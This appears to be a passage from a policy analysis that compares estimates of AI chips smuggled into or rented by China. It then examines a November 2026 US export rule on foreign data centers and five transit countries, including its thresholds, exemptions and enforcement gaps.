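Epoch AI allowed for these doubts in its model. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then made two more adjustments:

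1. It reduced the total for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80% of what is reported is accurate.
2. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its median for this detection rate is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. (A footnote puts the top of the range at 60%.)

The detection rate affects the estimate most. Using the midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed, the documented cases fall to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusting for accuracy reduces that to about 150,000. The true total is then about 600,000 if a quarter of smuggling is detected, 1.5 million if a tenth is, and about 190,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

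Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI took its median partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where estimated detection rates are 25% and 33%. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than drug smuggling, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. That is plausible, but tax authorities can audit people at random to estimate what they usually miss, and no such check exists for chip sales.

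#### The view from inside China

Epoch AI made a second estimate from the resale market in China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Seventy-five vendors selling 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000 a year, but the low ends of both ranges give a total of fewer than 8,000, and the high ends give 1.8 million.

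The vendor numbers come from reporters who contacted sellers. One vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of sales over about three months, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI adds chips that buyers import without a broker, its median estimate is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

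Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one from diversion cases. This produced the headline figure of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The bottom of Epoch AI's range is higher than the bottom of either estimate it averages, because averaging lets a low draw from one estimate offset a high draw from the other. That is reasonable only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. Both rely on some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the range.

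On the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the US developer xAI had. Smuggled chips' share of China's total could be as low as a fifth or as high as nearly 60%, based on Epoch AI's figures for legal imports and domestic production.

#### How it compares with earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security's earlier median estimate was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 chips for the same year. Epoch AI's larger figure of 660,000 is not directly comparable, because the Center's estimate counts chips and covers only one year.

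Most of the increase came in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 280,000 chips that year, about two-thirds more than in 2024, but the computing power tripled because about half of the chips were Blackwells.

CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can easily advertise chips they have not yet obtained or that other sellers are also advertising.

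ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, which is also within Epoch AI's range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. If CNAS was wrong about the number of vendors, the others may well have repeated the mistake.

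### What trade records suggest

Trade records provide a check that does not depend on counting vendors or guessing a detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Super Micro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, that would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter of the central estimate, through one country. (The 50 shipments that C4ADS found were worth only $13.4 million.)

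Malaysian and Chinese customs records may differ so much because exporters have a strong incentive to hide restricted servers from Malaysian customs. Importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, since selling them in China is legal.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses the same approach and estimates a much larger trade for 2026, at least about $11 billion excluding rented chips. At the same ratio, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling before 2026.

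Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, and Taiwan records where it was sent, so an ordinary office server shipped through Malaysia also adds to it.

The stronger evidence is price. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Such prices are hard to explain without AI chips. Not every server was necessarily restricted, and shippers can misstate values, but the prices make it hard to argue that large-scale smuggling is a myth.

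Patel, Doug and colleagues reported in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (November 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers would need over 100 megawatts. The 1.5 gigawatts is about 15 times as much, which converts roughly to around 2 million H100-equivalents. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range, although it covers most of another year. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so it is harder to check than Epoch AI's published cases.

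Recent allegations would also raise the total. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to Grunewald. That is more than all the chips in Epoch AI's database, though some chips may be counted in both.

### Estimates of rented chips

King's estimate of rented chips, a post of May 2026 for the newsletter The Substrate, starts from the supply side. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, took the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main US chip companies had sold since 2022 and removed those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

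1. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services leaves about 16 million.
2. Removing the chips that leading US AI developers use leaves about 11 million.
3. Sorting through the smaller and unidentified buyers leaves about 9 million.

The 9 million figure is an estimate of everything on the rental market, including what banks, universities and start-ups outside China rent. It is therefore only useful as a ceiling on how much Chinese companies rent.

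King's lower figure, 670,000, comes from press reports of what Chinese companies rent, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Four well-known Blackwell rentals (ByteDance's in Malaysia and Norway, Tencent's in Japan and INF Tech's in Jakarta) total about 55,000 chips, or 140,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the 670,000 therefore depends on less familiar deals, and some reported clusters may still have been under construction.

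ChinaTalk's analysts reached about 1 million in their own simulation. They also estimated China's total computing power, including chips it uses remotely, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague who started from demand got almost the same total. They did not compare numbers until both estimates were finished, but ChinaTalk warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

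#### Rentals inside the United States

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, published the newest estimate in December 2026. It covers six routes by which China gets AI computing power, including rentals in US data centers, which make up about 13% of Chinese remote access.

ByteDance accounts for most of the US share, Rogelberg reports. The Center expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

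These numbers give a rough worldwide total for renting. If ByteDance's 60,000 chips were the entire US share, or 13% of the total, the total would be about 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Other Chinese companies also rent in the US, so the total would be somewhat higher. The same calculation at the ends of the ByteDance range gives about 190,000 and 3.8 million, so it does little to narrow King's range.

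SemiAnalysis seems to think the US share is larger. Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on computing power in US data centers to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At the $80,000 a chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, ByteDance's 60,000 chips would cost about $5 billion, and even 200,000 would cost only $16 billion. One organisation may be counting costs that the other leaves out, such as buildings, or one of their estimates may be far off.

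SemiAnalysis also expects large Chinese internet companies to double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029. That is slow growth for this industry, since Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. But leased data centers will hold faster chips by 2029, so the computing power that Chinese companies rent could grow much more than the floor space.

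### The estimates side by side

| Source | Published | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | June 2025 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, known cases | April 2026 | Chips allegedly diverted or missing, 2024–25 | 282,000 H100-equivalents | None given |
| Epoch AI, model | April 2026 | All chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
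| Patel and colleagues | November 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |
| Nanos and colleagues | December 2026 | Probable AI servers entering China in 2026 | At least $11 billion | None given |
| King | May 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies rent | Probably near 670,000 H100-equivalents | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Center for Technology and Statecraft, in Rogelberg | December 2026 | ByteDance's rentals in the United States by the end of 2026 | 60,000 top Blackwells | 10,000 to 200,000 |

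### Adding owned and rented chips

Smuggled chips accumulate, since a chip that reached Shenzhen in 2024 probably still works in 2026, whereas a rental supplies computing time only until the contract ends.

Suppose that at the start of 2024 one Chinese company smuggles in 10,000 chips and another begins a three-year rental of 10,000 identical chips. Each has 10,000 chips at work on any given day during those three years. Adding up the rentals reported for 2024, 2025 and 2026 would give 30,000, wrongly suggesting that renting supplied three times as much. A running total would also be wrong if the rental had ended in December 2025, because it would still include those 10,000 chips in 2026, when the tenant had none.

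The channels can be compared fairly by the number of chips running in each on the same date, or by the chip-hours each supplies in the same year. King's figure is roughly a count of chips rented at one time, so it is comparable to Epoch AI's if most of the smuggled chips still work. The dollar value of a rental contract is not comparable to that of a smuggled shipment, because the contract may cover electricity, staff and several years of use.

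Some chips could also be counted in both the smuggled and rented columns. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are right, those servers are both smuggled and rented. Megaspeed's 50,000 disputed chips belong in the smuggled column if they are in China, and probably in the rented column if Nvidia did find them in Southeast Asian data centers.

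### Which channel is larger

Let *S* be the number of smuggled H100-equivalents and *R* the number rented. The rented share of the two channels together is:

*R* ÷ (*R* + *S*)

Renting supplies 50% of the combined total under the central estimates of 670,000 rented and 660,000 smuggled. Its share rises to 78% if smuggling is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range (290,000) and renting is at ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million. It falls to 30% if smuggling is at the top of Epoch AI's range (1.6 million) and renting is at 670,000.

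None of these assumptions is extreme, and changing the detection rate alone can reverse which channel supplies more. The evidence does not establish whether most of China's foreign computing power is smuggled or whether most of it is rented.

The balance between smuggled and rented computing power at the end of 2026 is even less certain. Adding SemiAnalysis's $11 billion to Epoch AI's central estimate would bring smuggling to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and the Center's figures imply a little more than 1.15 million rented. The two estimates are again close, but both rely on rough conversions from dollars or from one company's rentals.

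Estimates for the two channels combined agree more closely. Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures of 452,000 smuggled and 1 million rented add up to about half of its 2.8 million total.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that the United States will have six times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, and that the ratio would rise to twelve if the US government ended smuggling, remote access and H200 licences. If the American total stayed the same, ending all three would halve the Chinese total. Licensed H200s supply part of that half, though they had contributed little by November 2026, when Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China.

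These shares also depend on how many chips China makes for itself, which outsiders do not know well. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that even for data centers of all kinds, published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### What the totals leave out

The totals do not show how much of this computing power is used for training. A company can use the same cluster to train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Those customers may also be outside China. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in TikTok's US business, and Rogelberg points out that some of ByteDance's rentals in the United States may be unrelated to Chinese AI developers. A figure for rented chips is therefore an upper limit on what the tenants could have used for training, and the actual amount may be far lower.

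Training a leading model takes thousands of connected chips, so how the chips are grouped also matters. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would put 36,000 in one place, whereas many smuggled chips reach buyers a few hundred at a time. Three hundred such orders could add up to as many H100-equivalents as a large rented cluster, but they would be useless for a single big training run unless one company bought and connected all the chips. The Super Micro allegations suggest that some smuggling is on a much larger scale, but none of the estimates breaks its total down by the size of the final cluster.

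H100-equivalents can also mislead because they measure only peak speed. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but faster memory, which matters a great deal when running a trained model. A hundred H20s count as about 15 H100-equivalents, but they could serve many more users than 15 H100s.

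## The November 2026 rule on data centers and transit countries

In November 2026, BIS restricted both channels in a single rule. To limit leasing, it began requiring a licence for advanced chips going into any foreign data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. To limit diversion through transit hubs, it also began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

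### From the August draft to publication

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the Trump administration was working on controls on remote access and might share them with industry as soon as September. The article described the plan as a cut-down AI Diffusion Rule. That description fits the November rule, which adds five countries to an older list, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for the top chips worldwide.

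The rule appeared only after the Megaspeed affair became a political problem. Jensen Huang had just resigned from Nvidia, and the Treasury secretary had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting late. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which relied on two people familiar with the process, suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

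BIS released the rule's text on Monday, 16 November. President Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The timing was awkward because the two countries had a fragile trade truce.

According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS may have said this to share the credit or to distance itself from the text. Either way, its officials now have to interpret and enforce terms that, by BIS's account, other people wrote.

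The document is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, while BIS was still collecting public comments, and BIS can revise it later. It uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where older rules use "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the government's vocabulary, but the chips are the same.

### Who needs a licence for a data center

The data-center requirement is in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. As Morrison Foerster explains it, a company needs a licence when all of the following are true:

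- It is exporting, reexporting or transferring an item in category 3A090 or 4A090, a related ".z" item, or the associated software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is outside the requirement.
- It knows at the time that the item will go into a data center that serves companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
- It knows that the data center provides those companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total.

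Group D:5 also includes Russia, Iran and Cuba, but the large rentals that prompted the rule were Chinese. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies if a Singaporean cloud company passes the chips on to a tenant in Beijing.

For a new cluster, the server supplier, such as Dell or a distributor, usually needs the licence. For chips already in place, whoever makes the transfer needs it, whether that is the data center's owner, its operator or another party.

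BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese company applies to take delivery of the same chips outside China. On paper, then, a Malaysian neocloud applying to host ByteDance has a better chance than ByteDance would have if it applied to put its own servers in the same building. Case-by-case review still leaves BIS enough discretion to refuse nearly everyone.

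#### What a host must find out

Until November 2026, a host could rely on BIS's 2009 advice that it did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS now requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. ABC News describes this as a duty to identify end users.

The checks cover more companies than the licence requirement does. A Singaporean start-up with a 30% Chinese shareholder would prompt questions about who controls it, but renting to it needs no licence under § 744.24 if its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore.

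#### When the use changes later

The requirement also applies to changes after the chips arrive, even if the company that now holds them had no part in the original sale. If a Chinese tenant renting 600 H100s in Johor later expands to 800, it crosses the threshold, and the operator needs a licence even though no new chips have entered the building.

A change of ownership could have the same effect. If a company in Shenzhen buys a Japanese start-up that rents 5,000 H100s, the start-up's ultimate parent becomes Chinese. Once the operator knew of the purchase, it would probably need a licence to continue the rental. A well-drafted rental contract would therefore require tenants to report any change of parent.

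#### No exemption for small American content

Under § 744.24, sellers cannot rely on the 25% de minimis rule for foreign-made goods when someone in the supply chain knows about the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because BIS looks through the finished machine to the American items inside it.

The change probably matters little for ordinary AI servers, since accelerators make up most of their price. It could matter if someone installed a few restricted chips in a much larger foreign-made system.

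### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is 12 million divided by the TPP of one chip. The figures below use Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity. The B200 appears twice because Nvidia runs it slightly faster in its 72-chip racks than in ordinary eight-chip servers.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
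| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,830 | 758 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | about 36,000 | 334 |
| B200 in a GB200 NVL72 rack | about 40,000 | 301 |

It would take 95 eight-chip servers to hold 758 H100s. At $300,000 each, the servers would cost just under $30 million, and they would draw about a megawatt before cooling. That is a small order for a neocloud. A tenant using the newest racks would pass the threshold with its fifth rack.

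INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta has 2,304 B200s in such racks, or about 92 million TPP, almost eight times the threshold. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance and Aolani planned in Malaysia total about 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold. To avoid needing a licence, INF Tech would have to give up about 87% of its chips and ByteDance more than 99%.

The older Malaysian case, in which engineers flew in with suitcases of hard drives, is closer. They rented about 2,400 chips of an unspecified type. The total was more than three times the threshold if the chips were H100s, and just below it, at 11.98 million, if they were A100s.

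#### What a tenant can do below the threshold

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a tenant can use at once but not how long it can use them. A tenant with 757 H100s would need about five months to reach the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported using to train V3 on similar chips.

A tenant who stays below the threshold can therefore still train a model like DeepSeek's best of 2024 without a licence, given enough time, but training on the scale of ByteDance's planned cluster would be impractical. A job that takes three months on 36,000 B200s would take about 30 years on 300.

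This balance will change as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power, since the threshold is a fixed number. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold among the main issues companies should consider commenting on.

#### One tenant or all of them together

It is unclear whether an operator should add together the computing power its Chinese customers rent. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s from a data center, they have 15.8 million TPP combined, but only 1.6 million each.

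Wiley Rein's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describes the threshold as power supplied to "an entity". Morrison Foerster writes "companies", and BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its introduction. The word "aggregate" favours adding together the power supplied to different customers. A cautious operator would do so until BIS clarifies the point, which could make even small Chinese customers unattractive to a large host.

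### A tenant with chips at several sites

BIS applies the threshold to a single data center or to "linked data centers", because a tenant might divide its chips among several buildings. Linked data centers are connected so that they work as one system, sharing jobs and keeping copies of the same data. The link can be purely digital, so the buildings may be in different countries.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta from one operator. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. If the operator runs the two sites as one cloud region and moves jobs between them, the sites are linked and the operator needs a licence. If the sites share only an owner, each stays below the threshold.

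The result is less clear when the sites belong to different operators and the tenant itself connects them to use as one system. BIS could argue that the network counts regardless of who set it up. The operators could reply that they didn't know about it, which would often be true because each sees only its own site.

A tenant split this way also gets less useful computing from its chips. During training, the chips exchange results constantly, and a connection between two cities is far slower than the cables inside a data center. Developers can reduce the problem by making the sites exchange results less often, though this makes training somewhat less efficient.

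Splitting chips across sites has little disadvantage for running finished models, because each site can serve its own users. A Chinese company with 700 H100s at each of 40 unconnected data centers would have 28,000. If the sites really are separate, § 744.24 would not require a licence for any of them. The rule therefore restricts large training jobs much more than a service spread across many countries.

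Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This could keep a lightly used site from being counted together with a busy one. It would also make it easier for the operator to show which machines those customers can reach, and so to demonstrate compliance.

### A recommender company that also trains language models

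BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show a user. It gave online retailers and social media companies as examples and reasoned that these functions do not pose the same national security threat.

The exemption depends on what the chips do, not on who the tenant is. This is a problem for hosts because one Chinese internet company may both run a shopping app and develop language models. ByteDance, for example, depends heavily on recommendation and also trains the Doubao language models. The reported purpose of its Malaysian cluster included research, which seems different from running a recommender system.

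Consider an invented company in Shanghai that rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia.

| How it uses the chips | Likely result |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 choose products for shoppers | Exempt |
| 4,000 choose products and 1,000 train a language model | Licence needed, since 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold |
| 4,500 choose products and 500 train a language model | Probably no licence, if the exempt chips don't count towards the total |
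| All 5,000 choose products by day and train a language model at night | Licence needed |

The third row is the least certain. BIS introduced the exemption by saying the licence requirement "will not apply" to recommender systems, which suggests an operator can leave those chips out of the total. But BIS could also argue that one tenant has access to 5,000 chips and can reassign them at any time.

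Verification is difficult in every row. The same H100 can do both jobs, and some recommender systems use neural networks much like those in language models. A host that rents out bare metal cannot see which programs the tenant runs. It could measure electricity use, which varies with the time of day when the chips serve shoppers but stays near full power for weeks during a large training run. But companies also train their recommender systems, so a steady load does not prove that a tenant is building a language model.

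Most hosts will probably ask the tenant for a written statement and rely on it. If the statement is false, a host that had no warning signs can say it lacked knowledge. That defence would be weak for a host that had rented a 36,000-chip cluster to a well-known AI developer "for recommendations".

### Deadlines for existing tenants and shipments

A data center already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS threatens future export restrictions on operators that keep these tenants without a licence after the deadline, so those operators may be unable to buy more chips.

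Operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS's regulations generally allow up to 90 days to decide an application, and time spent waiting for information may not count toward that limit. An operator that spent December investigating its tenants could apply promptly in January and still have no answer in time. It would then have to suspend the tenant or risk continuing to serve it without a licence.

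If goods were already in transit when the rule took effect, BIS gave them 30 days to arrive, subject to conditions. That period ends on a Saturday, which probably explains why AIAIAI.FYI gives the last date as Monday, 21 December. The grace period does not cover servers that were still in a factory on 19 November.

### The licence for five countries

The second requirement applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese company is involved. BIS described the five as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

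Before the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS required licences to send the most advanced chips to a group of countries that included the UAE. It has now restored that requirement and extended it to the five countries.

For four of them, the public record helps explain the choice:

- Malaysia is where customs seized 72 servers at an airport and where several of the largest Chinese rentals are.
- Singapore is prosecuting people for lying to server suppliers, and Megaspeed is based there.
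- Thailand is part of the alleged route in the Florida case, and the alleged buyers in the Georgia case were Thai companies.
- Indonesia hosts INF Tech's cluster, and servers reaching China from there have had suspiciously high prices.

Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. It is not on the route in the main US or Singaporean prosecutions, and C4ADS's trade records pointed to India, Vietnam and Malaysia. BIS may have unpublished intelligence, or it may expect Chinese demand to move to Brazil. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also raises the choice of countries as an open question.

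#### What changes for a distributor

In mid-2025, a distributor could bring H100 servers into a Malaysian free trade zone as stock without a US licence if nobody knew they were going to a barred buyer. The server maker now needs a licence before it ships them there. This is a much stronger check because BIS can examine the distributor before the servers leave the factory, instead of reconstructing later what the maker knew.

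The requirement also covers transfers within each country. A Malaysian data center generally needs a licence to sell used H100s to another Malaysian company, even if both are entirely local.

Servers that only pass through a Singaporean free trade zone on the way to Australia should not need the Singapore licence, because the EAR bases licence requirements on destination. This benefits honest traders, but BIS still has to rely on the declared destination, the detail smugglers have most often falsified.

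#### The exemption for American companies

Chips going to a company that is based in the United States or has an American ultimate parent do not need the five-country licence. Stan says companies using this exemption must file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Johor by reporting its deliveries, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there needs a licence for the same servers. BIS can defend the distinction by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish, but host governments may see it as a commercial advantage for American firms.

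An American address is also weak evidence that a company is honest. The front company in the Florida case was in Tampa, and the Texas businessman who pleaded guilty ran an American company. Much of the rule's effect depends on the monthly reports and on whether anyone checks them.

The exemption covers only the five-country licence. If an American cloud company's Malaysian data center supplies a Chinese tenant with more than 12 million TPP, § 744.24 still applies.

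### Pressure on host governments

The Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It listed possible responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved

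The first is the most striking, because it would punish a country's ordinary exporters for what happens in its data centers. A Malaysian furniture company could lose American sales because a neocloud in Johor served ByteDance.

A host government does not have to enforce US export controls, but this threat gives it more to lose by declining. BIS has not explained how much a government must do to avoid "tolerating" evasion. In November, for example, Malaysia's trade minister was publicly unsure which law he could use against a company that supplied Chinese users from its own data centers. Washington could regard that as tolerance or as a gap in Malaysian law. The minister's planned law on disclosing operators and GPU numbers would make Malaysia's position easier to defend.

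### Chinese-designed chips made abroad

The rule also covers chip factories. Chinese companies can seek computing power by designing their own accelerators and having a factory outside China make them. To prevent this, BIS had already told manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips. A manufacturer could overcome the presumption in several ways, such as by showing that a chip was too simple to be restricted.

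BIS now allows fewer options when the designer is in a country where advanced chips require a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent can also matter. For leasing and transit, the main effect is to make one alternative harder for companies that lose access to Nvidia's chips.

### What remains outside the rule

The largest gap is in the United States, where neither new licence requirement applies because a domestic delivery is not an export. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers in the United States, or rent capacity in them, and use them from abroad.

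By one estimate, the US accounts for a small share of Chinese companies' remote access to chips, but that share could grow now that large rentals elsewhere need licences. A company that loses access to 36,000 chips in Malaysia has a strong reason to rent the same number from an American provider. Its main obstacles would be that it has to find that many available chips and would face closer scrutiny from the US government. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority to restrict such rentals.

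If tenants do move, the United States would be able to better monitor rentals that it could barely track abroad. But the move would do little to keep this computing power from Chinese developers, which was the original aim.

The rule also leaves a gap for transit hubs outside the five countries. A new company in India or the Philippines can still buy advanced chips without a country-based licence, as Malaysian companies could before November. The headquarters test and § 744.24 both apply there, but only if the seller has knowledge. Smugglers who can no longer buy easily in Malaysia may try other countries, and the Commerce Secretary would have to add each one after the trade had started to move there.

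The five-country licence also does little to stop buyers from obtaining chips inside the United States and exporting them with false papers, as happened in Texas. Nanos and colleagues think that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source, though the supporting data are available only to subscribers.

### Governments' reactions

Supporters of tighter controls in Congress welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). ABC News reports that senators still want further measures, including a power for Congress to review licences for selling advanced chips to China.

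Stan reports that China has threatened countermeasures. She also quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who described the rule as a way to "close off indirect access" and linked it to both smuggling through Southeast Asia and remote use.

Malaysia and Singapore have responded cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister told data centers to comply, and Singapore's prime minister offered to help with US checks while his government assessed the effects.

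### Suppliers have gone further than the law

As Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), Nvidia had started to limit Chinese rentals before BIS acted. Its quota of 51% non-Chinese business can be looser or stricter than the rule. Under the quota, a provider could rent 49% of a 36,000-chip Blackwell cluster to Chinese tenants, nearly 60 times BIS's threshold. A small provider that rented 700 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would break the quota but stay below the threshold.

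Since the rule, some suppliers have refused to sell to neoclouds that have any Chinese tenants, in effect replacing BIS's threshold of 758 H100s with zero. This makes sense for them because a seller can't easily monitor how many chips each tenant is using six months after a sale, and losing one customer costs less than an export-control case.

Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had asked the companies that build its servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that even existing orders will not arrive. If the halt covers every buyer, it goes further than the rule, which exempts American-owned data centers. The halt could also last only while companies apply for licences and set up their monthly reports.

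These reports are second-hand, but they fit with the delayed loans and the thousands of B300s that have come up for sale. They also help explain why Asian data centers are looking for American business. An American tenant does not count towards the threshold, and an American buyer can take over the chips without the five-country licence.

Prices suggest that some leased chips could be smuggled if the rule ends many rentals without better checks on resale. B300 rents have fallen recently, as one would expect if Chinese tenants left the market. Meanwhile, Downing reported on 9 November that a B300 rack cost as much as $2.8 million on the black market. The rule cannot have caused that price, because it took effect ten days later, although Nvidia's own restrictions may have contributed. Still, unwanted chips in Southeast Asia and high prices in China give owners a reason to smuggle.

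### Whether BIS can enforce it

Bureaucracy Times questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. Its new duties are to process licence applications for five more countries, decide on existing tenants by February, read monthly reports and look for data centers that should have applied but didn't. BIS already had few officers to carry out checks abroad.

Unlicensed rentals will be harder to find than unlicensed shipments. When a tenant goes from renting 700 H100s to renting 7,000, no customs form records the change. BIS would have to learn of the increase from an employee, a competitor, a bank's loan documents or a company filing like the one that exposed ByteDance's rental in Norway.

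BIS's main advantage is that most neoclouds want to keep growing. An operator that plans to buy 22,000 chips next year cannot risk losing its supply over one tenant. The threat of losing supply is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs, particularly if a single Chinese customer provides most of its revenue.

Licence applications could also give BIS its first official list of large Chinese rentals abroad by February, because an operator that wants to keep a Chinese tenant has to disclose the tenant and the size of the cluster. The list would leave out operators that did not apply, but inspectors could compare it with the manufacturers' sales records and start with the large buyers that are missing.
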